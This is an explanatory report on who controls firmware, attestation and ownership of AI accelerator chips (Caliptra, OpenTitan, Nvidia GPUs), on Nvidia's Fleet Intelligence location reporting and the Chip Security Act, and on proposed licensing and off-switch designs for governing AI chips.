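When the chip powers on, Caliptra runs code from read-only memory and receives a firmware image. The image carries public keys and signatures from both the vendor and the owner. Caliptra makes these checks before it runs the firmware:

1. It hashes the vendor's list of keys and compares the result with a hash that the manufacturer stored in fuses.
2. It confirms that the vendor's current key is on the list and that no fuse marks the key as revoked.
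3. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the owner hash stored in the chip, if there is one.
4. It verifies the vendor's signature.
5. It verifies the owner's signature.
6. It hashes each part of the firmware and compares the results with the hashes that the vendor and the owner signed.
7. It refuses firmware with a security version below the minimum set in fuses, unless another fuse has turned this check off.

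Each party signs twice, once with a conventional algorithm and once with a quantum-resistant one.

Caliptra then extends a PCR with the vendor's key hash, the owner's key hash and the hash of the first firmware module. It also records several security settings, including whether the owner hash came from fuses. It combines the PCR's value with a chip-specific secret to generate an attestation key, so a different owner key produces a different attestation key. That key's certificate includes a hash that covers both the vendor's and the owner's keys. A company that expects its own key on a new accelerator can tell from the attestation if somebody else has installed theirs instead.

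### What a chip maker may leave out

Caliptra always requires both signatures and records both keys. However, the chip maker may leave out the stored owner hash. Caliptra then accepts whatever owner key the image contains, so the owner's signature loses most of its value.

In a companion specification for the read-only code, CHIPS Alliance explains that the keys and signatures are in a part of the image that nobody signs. Anyone who has firmware signed by the vendor can therefore add a key of their own and a matching signature. The attestation would show the unfamiliar key, but only to a verifier who checked for it. (The companion specification describes the owner-hash comparison without an exception for chips that have no stored hash, so a buyer should confirm how a particular chip behaves.)

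Even without a stored hash, any firmware update that Caliptra installs while the machine is running must use the same owner key as the firmware loaded at startup. This restriction lasts until the next full restart. If an update fails the checks, Caliptra keeps running the old version.

The specification allows someone to program the owner hash after the chip leaves the factory. It requires the chip maker to control who can do this but does not prescribe how. A chip could therefore support an owner hash that only the chip maker or its chosen partners can program.

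### The owner's veto in four cases

Suppose a company buys accelerators that contain Caliptra, and each chip stores the hash of the company's key. The result of installing new Caliptra firmware depends on who has signed it:

| Signatures on the new firmware | Chip stores the company's key hash | Chip stores no owner hash |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor only | Does not start | Does not start until someone adds an owner signature, using any key |
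| Company only | Does not start | Does not start |
| Vendor and company | Starts if it passes the other checks | Starts if it passes the other checks |
| Neither | Does not start | Does not start |

In the first case, the vendor might have released an update with an unwelcome restriction. The company can withhold its signature and keep the version it has. The veto also helps if someone steals the vendor's private key, because malicious firmware would still need the company's signature.

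In the second case, the company might have found and fixed a flaw in the published source code. It can compile and sign the corrected version, but the chip will not run it until the vendor signs it too. If the vendor refuses or has gone out of business, the company has to keep using the flawed version.

The vendor signs an ordinary update, and the owner then tests it and adds its own signature. When both signatures are required, an intruder who has written new firmware would need both private keys to sign it.

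The company can therefore block new firmware, but it cannot run firmware that the vendor has not signed. Blocking an update leaves the old firmware's known flaws in place, and because the attestation identifies the firmware, a verifier can refuse to deal with the company until it updates.

The table assumes that nobody tampers with the signature check. An attacker can sometimes get past it by disturbing the chip's voltage at exactly the right moment, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Part II* of a report on hardware that could enforce rules on AI developers. An owner has the physical access this attack requires. Caliptra's specification calls for countermeasures, but their strength depends partly on how each manufacturer builds the chip.

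Petrie and Aarne propose that such hardware accept new rules only when enough parties, named in advance, have approved them. Caliptra's double signature is a simple version of this idea, in which two parties must agree. It would suit an agreement where neither side trusts the other to change the firmware alone. It would work less well for a regulator, because an owner could block an update that closed a loophole.

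### How much of the chip the veto covers

The two signatures apply to Caliptra's own firmware, which may be a small part of the code on an accelerator. In "passive mode", Caliptra receives measurements of the chip's other firmware from the rest of the chip and reports them in attestations, but it does not control whether that firmware runs. The chip maker's code determines what runs, so the owner may have no veto over the firmware that controls the accelerator's computing cores.

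CHIPS Alliance added a second arrangement, "subsystem mode", in version 2.0 in July 2025. In this mode Caliptra also authorises the chip's other firmware by comparing each piece with a signed list of hashes. Under the general specification, Caliptra checks the list using keys from its own firmware image, but the specification does not state whether both the vendor and the owner have to sign the list. A purchaser who wants a veto over all the firmware needs to find this out from the chip maker.

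### A new identity for a new owner

Caliptra also lets an owner guard against someone who copied the chip's secrets before delivery. Each chip leaves the factory with a secret from which it derives its first identity key, and the vendor certifies that key. Anyone who copied the secret could impersonate the chip.

When installing the machine, the owner can have the chip generate a random value and burn it into fuses. The chip combines this value with the factory secret to derive a second identity key, which the thief cannot reproduce. The owner records the public half of the second key and then accepts only reports that trace back to it. The first registration must happen over a secure connection, because otherwise the thief could register a false key.

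The fuses have room for only two such values, so a second-hand buyer may find both slots full. If so, the chip still works, but the buyer cannot renew its identity.

The owner can also certify the chip's identity keys with its own certificate authority, which is useful for a company that checks its own machines. A bank or regulator that distrusts the company would still want the vendor's certificate.

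Resale is a further problem if the owner hash is in fuses, because the buyer cannot replace it and so depends on the seller's private key for every update. The chip then has two permanent approvers, whereas AMD's fuses fix only one. Under the companion specification, Caliptra's start-up code accepts a command that installs an owner hash before the firmware loads, along with other commands intended for ownership transfer. A chip maker could avoid the problem by using these commands to keep the hash in rewritable storage.

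### How OpenTitan divides the code

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, managed by the non-profit company lowRISC. It gives the owner more freedom than Caliptra does, because the owner can run code that the chip's maker has not signed. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes four stages of start-up:

| Stage | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Read-only memory (ROM) | The silicon maker sets it permanently during manufacture |
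| ROM extension | The silicon maker signs it and any updates |
| Bootloader | The owner signs it |
| Kernel | The owner signs it |

The owner can write, sign and run its own bootloader and kernel on the chip, but it cannot change the ROM extension, which checks the bootloader against the owner's keys. According to the copy of OpenTitan's documentation in Google's Open Se Cura project, the ROM extension also handles attestation and ownership transfer because both need the silicon maker's keys. The owner therefore cannot use its own software to falsify the maker's attestation.

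This division also protects later owners. As OpenTitan's guide to secure boot points out, a new owner has to trust the silicon maker but not the previous owners, since none of them could change the lowest layers.

These powers apply only to the OpenTitan chip. If a server maker puts an OpenTitan chip beside an accelerator, the owner can choose its software but does not gain the power to sign the accelerator's firmware.

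### How an OpenTitan chip changes hands

OpenTitan's draft transfer protocol gives each owner several keys with different purposes:

- The owner key signs a configuration file that contains the other public keys. The draft suggests keeping the private half offline and requiring several people to approve its use.
- Application keys sign the owner's software.
- The unlock key starts a transfer.
- The activate key completes it.

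Suppose one company sells a chip to another and knows in advance who the buyer is. The transfer then has five steps:

1. The seller uses its unlock key to sign a command that contains the buyer's public key and a random number from the chip. After a restart, the chip accepts a new configuration only from that buyer.
2. The seller delivers the chip.
3. The buyer writes a configuration with its own keys to a spare page of memory and restarts the chip. The ROM extension checks that the configuration is valid.
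4. The buyer installs its own signed software in the unused half of the chip's storage and restarts again. If the ROM extension finds no valid software there, it starts the old software, and the buyer can try again.
5. The buyer signs a command with its activate key. The ROM extension replaces the seller's configuration with the buyer's and locks the chip.

As in remote attestation, the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old message.

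The seller can also unlock the chip for any new owner. This is convenient when the seller goes through a dealer and does not know the final buyer, but a thief who intercepts the unlocked chip could claim it. An owner worried about theft of the unlock key can restrict that key to changes that keep the same owner.

The silicon maker's code carries out an ordinary transfer, but the maker itself takes no part, which is a disadvantage when something goes wrong. If a company goes bankrupt and loses its unlock key, nobody can start the transfer in the normal way. A chip can also end up in a recovery state, where it has no owner and cannot accept one without help from the company that prepared that version of the product.

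In *Ownership Transfer*, OpenTitan's separate description of the process, the silicon maker can also approve a new owner. This might rescue chips whose owners have lost their keys, but it gives the maker a say in who can own them. According to an OpenTitan document on the same process, whoever approves the new owner's keys can limit which devices those keys work on. Later transfers cannot remove such a limit, so a second-hand buyer has reason to ask whether one exists.

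### Who holds the owner key on an AI accelerator

The general Caliptra specification covers GPUs and other accelerators but does not name any product that contains the design. The list of contributors does not show which companies have adopted it either. Nvidia, for example, has engineers on the list but also has its own keys for signing GPU firmware. Even an accelerator that contains Caliptra would give its purchaser very little control if the chip were in passive mode with no stored owner hash.

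The specification also does not settle whether the "owner" is the cloud operator, the server maker or the final purchaser. The veto belongs to whoever has the private key that matches the stored hash. CHIPS Alliance expects the owner to receive new chips at its own facility and program them in a secure environment. It also describes control over firmware rollback as critical for "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies. Both statements fit a cloud operator that buys and installs its own accelerators. The operator's customers would have no veto, since they only rent the machines.

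A smaller company might buy a complete server from a server maker that has already stored its own key hash in the chip. Every firmware update would then need signatures from the chip vendor and the server maker, and the company could not approve or block any update. If the hash is in fuses, the company could not replace it with its own. Attestation would let the company check whether the chip holds its key, but only after the server had arrived.

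## Signed firmware and location checks in Nvidia data-centre GPUs

Nvidia alone signs the firmware for its data-centre GPUs, and it certifies the key that each GPU uses for attestation. Buyers have no equivalent of the owner signature in Caliptra or the owner keys in OpenTitan. In November 2026 Nvidia also announced that certain foreign cloud companies would have to run software that reports on their GPUs. Nvidia can enforce this requirement by choosing which companies to supply, though the chips themselves do not enforce it.

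### Who signs the firmware

A GPU contains several small processors that start the chip, manage its power and clock speed, and carry out requests from the driver. An owner can replace the driver, which is part of the operating system and runs on the computer's main processor, but not the GPU's firmware, because the most important functions work only with firmware that Nvidia has signed.

The developers of Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, ran into this restriction on graphics cards that Nvidia launched in late 2014. They had written their own firmware for earlier cards, but for these they had to wait for Nvidia to release signed files, which they could redistribute but not change. In 2016 Nvidia released the files needed for 3D graphics, but not the firmware that manages power. Without it, Nouveau could not raise the cards' clock speed above the low level set at startup.

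Nvidia later moved much of the driver's work into firmware on a processor inside the GPU. In May 2022 it published the source code of its own Linux kernel driver, and since Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, Nouveau has been able to use the same signed firmware. Newer cards can now run at full speed with an open-source driver. But the firmware is still closed, and owners who rebuild the driver can change the commands it sends to the firmware but not how the firmware handles them.

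| Software | Whose signature the GPU requires | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware stored on the card | Nvidia's | Install another version that Nvidia has signed, if the card accepts it |
| Firmware that the driver loads | Nvidia's | Choose the version by choosing a driver release |
| Kernel driver | None | Modify and rebuild it, or use a different one |
| Programs that run on the GPU | None | Run any program |

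If the server uses Secure Boot, Linux may also check the driver's signature. An owner can pass this check by enrolling a key, as with any other kernel module, but there is no similar option for the GPU's firmware.

Owners control many settings. On recent data-centre models they can divide one GPU among up to seven users, lower its power limit within a range Nvidia sets, and turn on confidential computing, which stops the server's operating system from reading a customer's data on the GPU. They can also decline a firmware update, but each driver release needs matching firmware, so an owner who declines has to keep an old driver and its known flaws.

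### How a GPU attests to its state

Nvidia gives each GPU its own private key during manufacture and certifies the matching public key. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, relies on such keys for remote attestation. According to Nvidia's introduction to the service, the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and a program on the server sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. That service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

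Fleet Intelligence repeats this check daily, or whenever the customer asks. It attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

A customer can use Nvidia's published tools to check a GPU's evidence without the online service, but still depends on Nvidia's certificates and reference values. As with a TPM, the owner can decline to send a report but cannot have the GPU sign false measurements.

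The signed measurements are useful to someone who rents a GPU and distrusts the company that owns it, like the hospital in the SGX example. They show only that the GPU is genuine and runs known firmware, not who owns it or which country it is in.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20. Nvidia had designed this accelerator to meet US export limits on sales to China, and the US government had agreed weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a tracking or remote shutdown function.

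Nvidia denied the allegation and published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on 5 August. The company argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", which attackers could exploit. It gave the example of the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government access to users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip's design.

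Nvidia rejected comparisons between a GPU kill switch and the functions that let a phone's owner find or erase a lost phone, because those functions are optional software under the user's control. It said it supported diagnostic and monitoring software that ran with the user's knowledge and consent.

The argument is strong against a remote shut-off, since anyone who stole the key could disable many machines at once, but weaker against a function that can only report a GPU's location. It also leaves out Nvidia's existing power to sign new firmware that restricts a GPU. Owners could not remove the restriction from that firmware. They could refuse to install it, but would then have to stay on old software.

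Purchasers also cannot fully verify Nvidia's denial, because they cannot read the firmware's source code. They can reduce the risk by keeping the GPUs off the internet, which blocks remote commands. This works for a laboratory with its own data centre but not for a company that rents its GPUs to customers online.

### Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool

In December 2025 Nvidia announced the service that became Fleet Intelligence, which it called "opt-in" and "customer-installed". It repeated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that can read data about the GPUs but cannot change their settings. The agent sends the data to a portal on Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can look for faults, overheating and idle machines.

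Nvidia offers the service free of charge and publishes the agent's source code under an open-source licence, according to the Nvidia (2026) page for the program. Customers can therefore check what it sends. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* also lists the data, which includes:

- the serial number and unique identifier of each GPU
- the server's name, its public and private IP addresses, and the hardware addresses of its network connections
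- the versions of the operating system, driver and GPU firmware
- the size, use and serial numbers of the server's disks
- clock speeds, temperatures, memory use and memory errors

The list of machine data has no separate entry for location. The closest entry is the public IP address, which internet services routinely use to estimate a user's country. The portal groups servers into "compute zones" that represent physical or cloud locations. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* tells customers to assign servers to these zones themselves, so a zone shows where the customer says a server is.

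According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Reuters reported that the software could also estimate location from the time messages took to travel between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. The estimate would be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not formally confirmed this function, but *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, says that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a GPU was in.

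At this stage the service could do little against smuggling. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an operator could decline to use it.

### How much a location check can prove

An operator controls the server that runs the agent, so the operator could change the open-source agent to report a different IP address or could route the agent's traffic through another country. The GPU's signed measurements would still pass because they contain no location.

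A stronger method checks the GPU's location by timing its reply to a message. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the message, the GPU uses its key to prove its identity in the reply, and the server measures the delay. Because the signals can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far the GPU can be from the server. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US research group, described the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

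Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance in each direction:

maximum distance = 100 km × (total delay − signing time), with both times in milliseconds

Suppose a company says its GPU is in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the GPU's signed reply 15 milliseconds after sending a request. If the GPU needs at least 5 milliseconds to sign, it is at most 1,000 km from the server. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 31 milliseconds. An operator can make a GPU seem farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

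The method fails if someone extracts the GPU's private key, since any computer in Singapore could then sign the reply. It also depends on an accurate value for the signing time. If the operator could get a signature 5 milliseconds faster than the server assumed, the GPU could be 500 km beyond the calculated limit.

Tom's Hardware's summary of the Reuters report mentions timed messages but not whether the GPU signs them. If the replies come from ordinary server software instead, a computer in the permitted country could reply for a GPU somewhere else. Fleet Intelligence would then be a convenient way for honest operators to show where their GPUs are, but it would not stop a determined smuggler.

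### The requirement of November 2026

Nvidia faced growing political pressure in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US authorities were investigating for suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. That month Nvidia began requiring companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become Nvidia Cloud Partners to use Fleet Intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

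On 30 November Nvidia announced a broader rule that would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said customers could use the software to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It added that its staff would continue to visit customers' sites to check that GPUs were where they should be. The service then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions Nvidia had sold.

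The agent is still software that the customer installs, and it cannot switch off a GPU. In that sense Nvidia kept its August 2025 promise. But Nvidia had also contrasted hardware controls with optional software, and the software was now mandatory for these customers.

TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* noted that Nvidia did not explain how it would enforce the rule or what penalties it would impose. The consequ
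ences of refusal are clearer under the earlier rule for cloud partners, which denied partner status to any company that did not enrol. That status brings Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its scarce chips.

Refusing to use the software might also make it harder to get an export licence. In November BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An executive at a US server company with customers in Malaysia said his company would adopt the software if that helped it get approval (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nobody has shown that BIS favours applicants who use it.

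### Control through supply

Nvidia's keys prevent an operator from passing off other hardware as a genuine GPU or faking a GPU's firmware measurements, but they do not make the operator run the agent. A GPU computes just as fast without the agent, and the operator can uninstall the agent at any time. Nvidia's terms of supply give the operator a reason to keep it running, because an operator that removes it risks losing its next order.

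The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in 2003 that the right to refuse attestation would mean little if people could not do without the services that required it. A neocloud is in a similar position, because its business depends on a steady supply of new accelerators and few alternatives match Nvidia's. But the foundation was mainly concerned with banks and websites making demands of the public, whereas here the vendor makes the demand of companies, which can read the terms before they buy and may be able to negotiate.

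This kind of pressure works best on customers who plan to order again. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers typically import GPUs legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them to China, and that the shell company then disappears. Such a company has no future orders to lose. The requirement may still help if Nvidia insists on enrolment before delivery, because investigators would have a reason to visit if a GPU stopped reporting soon after it arrived. But GPUs also stop reporting when they break or when an operator takes them offline, so a lapse in reporting would not be enough to prove smuggling.

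### What the Chip Security Act would require

A law could extend location checks to customers and vendors that Nvidia's terms do not cover. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, two months before China questioned Nvidia. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026.

Accounts of the vote differ. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that afternoon that the committee had approved the bill by voice vote. The Lobby's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*, lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0, and The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the same figure. The recorded vote is better supported. The committee might have approved the amendments by voice before recording a vote on the whole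 bill.

The committee's version would have exporters use security mechanisms that could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a detailed text that June, which he offered as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. It covers AI chips for data centres that companies export or move within a foreign country, and allows several kinds of mechanism:

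| Mechanism | Where the evidence comes from | Does it need software or a key on the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audit or inventory | A visit to the approved site | No |
| Periodic attestation | A US-based company or its subsidiary, or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable | No |
| Location check by "ping" | Messages between the chip and a trusted landmark server | Yes |
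| Another method or a combination | Whatever the Commerce Department accepts as strong evidence | Depends on the method |

In this bill, "attestation" means a company's formal statement that it can account for all its chips, and involves no cryptographic signature. A US company that relied on this option would have to show that it kept secure control of the chips at all times, including during repairs and disposal.

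The Reuters report *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, published in The Standard, says the bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors. Huizenga's text, however, would let the Commerce Department accept audits instead and set different rules for different regions and companies.

The June text gives the department these deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

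- **210 days:** report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose.
- **270 days:** publish draft rules.
- **One year:** issue the final rules and require a mechanism on exported chips.
- **Two years, then annually for three years:** assess whether chips need stronger mechanisms, which the department could later make compulsory.

The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The final rules might require companies to report chips that fail a check, including chips with signs of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and the department met certain other conditions.

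The text does not direct the department to require anything that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). It also does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips in the United States. However, it does not ban kill switches, because another clause preserves the department's powers under other laws. A purchaser who wants a firm guarantee would need stronger wording.

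### Supporters, the industry and CSET

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that export limits mean little if nobody knows where the chips go after a sale. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military (the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). The advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the bill, arguing that it would make existing controls more effective (*H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026)).

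There is good evidence that smuggling happens, but its scale is disputed. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. A week before the committee's vote, US prosecutors announced charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Nvidia maintained in October 2026 that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. Even if that is right, checks might still be useful, since nobody can count the chips that smugglers have hidden.

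The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. According to Infobae, which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, the association considered the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Huizenga's June text addresses part of this objection by limiting the first requirements to techniques that are already feasible and offering audits as an alternative. Transformer reported that developers had demonstrated location checks on H100s, but this does not show that the checks would work on hundreds of thousands of GPUs whose operators might try to cheat.

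Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster has an interest in showing that the bill is practical, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more plausible.

According to the same report, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that ping-based location checks would be the cheapest of the bill's options. This is plausible because a server can contact thousands of chips without anyone travelling to a data centre. MIT Technology Review also considered these checks the hardest option to evade, but that depends on whether the chip itself signs the timed reply. An inspector who finds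 an empty rack can expose a deception that a weak ping check would miss, so combining the two methods could help.

### The bill's standing in December 2026

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, included the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The House and Senate still had to agree on a final text.

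Congress was still considering the chip measures on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The head of an AI security advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%. If the Chip Security Act became law that month, the timetable in Huizenga's text would require exported chips to have a security mechanism by December 2027.

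The Act would help the US government find a diverted chip but would not let it turn the chip off. Foster planned to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify a licence to operate.

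## Which owner powers defeat a licensed accelerator's rules

Foster's planned bill would need chips that check for permission before they compute. Researchers have published three designs that could do this: offline licensing, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and embedded off-switches. Each works only if the owner lacks certain powers, including some that PC owners have or that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wanted them to have.

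### Offline licensing

An accelerator with offline licensing computes only while it has a valid licence, a small signed file that allows a limited amount of use. The idea comes from two January 2024 reports, one by RAND and one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update.

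The design depends on two private keys, and the owner has neither. A regulator uses one to sign licences, and the chip maker uses the other to sign the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. The maker could therefore replace the regulator's key in an update, so it has more power than the regulator, even though the regulator decides who gets a licence.

Each licence names one chip, has its own number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. Suppose a company owns chip 4821, which has already used licence 16. The regulator issues licence 17, for 10¹⁵ cycles. The chip then goes through these steps:

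1. It starts up and confirms that the maker signed its firmware.
2. It finds licence 17 in its memory and confirms that the licence is for chip 4821.
3. It confirms that 17 is higher than the last licence number it recorded.
4. It confirms that the allowance is a reasonable number.
5. It uses the regulator's public key to verify the signature.
6. It permanently records licence 17 as used and adds 10¹⁵ cycles to its allowance.
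7. It runs normally, subtracting each cycle from the allowance. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

If a check fails, the chip requests a valid licence and does no other work. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, licence 17 would last just under eight days. If the company switched the chip off before then, it would lose the rest of the allowance.

The chip does not need an internet connection, because the company could email its chip numbers to the regulator and load the licences itself. Petrie does not say who the regulator should be, but thinks it should probably not be the chip maker, which has a conflict of interest because denying licences could bring it bad publicity.

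In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Public documentation suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rated on-chip metering as still requiring research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Ansari was mainly assessing meters that count arithmetic operations. Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, which all AI chips can do, so it may be easier to build.

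### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, proposed a more general design called flexHEG. The design would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. It could sign statements about the chip's work and, if configured to, block work that broke a rule.

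The statements can leave out details. Suppose three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to training a model. Their guarantee processors can add these up and sign a statement that the total was below the limit of 10. A regulator learns that the company stayed within the limit, but not how much computation it used.

Each device signs these statements with a private key, which it erases if it detects tampering. Other keys are used to approve changes to the rules, and the design leaves open who holds them. Petrie and colleagues write that the power to set rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner "up to a quorum of states". An owner with this power can still make a binding commitment by setting a rule that the owner cannot remove for a fixed period.

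*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a basic arrangement for an international agreement in which a small group of states must all sign each update. Each version of the rules expires after a period such as three months, so owners have to install the next one. If the states cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current version, so one state cannot shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature.

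Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of flexHEG is feasible but expect strong physical security to take several years. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all leading accelerators. The new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari found no published answer to how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip.

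### Embedded off-switches

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building the licence check into the accelerator's circuits as thousands of small "security blocks". Each block would stop a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing, when its licence ran out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

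The party that issues licences, which Petrie calls the authoriser, keeps its private key away from the chip. The matching public key is part of the circuit, so neither the owner nor the maker can replace it after manufacture. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser is, but suggests a national regulator or a group of countries with an agreement. If the authoriser lost every copy of its private key, the chips would stop permanently, so he recommends backups in several places.

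To renew its licence, a block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so every restart requires new licences. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day. They would need two billion licences a day, so the process would have to be almost entirely automatic.

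This design is only a proposal and would require new chips. Ansari puts it in the same research-and-development category and cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

| | Offline licensing | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves use or rules? | A regulator | Anyone from the owner to a group of states | An authoriser that Petrie leaves open |
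| Where is the approver's public key? | In firmware that the maker signs | In the guarantee processor | In the chip's circuits |
| Who can replace that key later? | The maker | The existing approvers | Nobody |
| How mature is it? | Detailed design for existing chips | Outline design with a research plan | Detailed design for future chips |

### The owner as a possible adversary

All three designs account for an owner who might try to break the rules. Embedded off-switches, for example, are meant to withstand a well-funded secret organisation and, ideally, a national government that possesses the chips.

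EFF had objected to this assumption in 2003. Schoen wrote that EFF's most fundamental concern was that the designers of trusted computing deliberately considered the computer's owner a threat. He called the owner's lack of control over attestations "an unacceptably grave design flaw". In EFF's announcement of his report, he said that helping people defend their computers was progress but "treating computer owners themselves as the bad guys is not".

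Schoen also complained that the industry did not mention this purpose when it promoted trusted computing to the public. The designers of governed accelerators say openly that they want to send a chip to someone who may be an adversary and still control what that person does with it. Schoen had accepted that Owner Override would rule out such applications.

**Export enforcement.** A government that approves a chip export has little direct control after delivery. Licences would let it cut off chips that an inspector found missing, and smuggled chips would stop working once their allowances ran out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that reliable location reports would also let honest buyers prove they had not passed chips to restricted parties, which could reduce their compliance work. Petrie suggests that governments might allow sales they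 would otherwise prohibit. Buyers would lose both benefits if owners could falsify the reports, because an honest owner's report would then prove nothing.

Two rival states might each be willing to limit the size of their AI training runs if they could be sure the other was doing the same. But neither wants the other's inspectors in its laboratories, and neither would trust a report that the other could edit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a simple model to test whether such an agreement would last. In the model, both states would probably keep to the agreement if they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without it, valued winning the race about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and thought that breaking the agreement first would give them no more than a 75% chance of winning. These figures are assumptions, so the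 result shows only that a stable agreement is possible.

Supporters also cite precedents, such as those CNAS listed in a second report in December 2024: the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks of chips in its own data centres, and video games' use of TPMs. The iPhone and the games are fair comparisons because both restrict the device's owner. Google's case differs because it is checking its own machines, which EFF never opposed.

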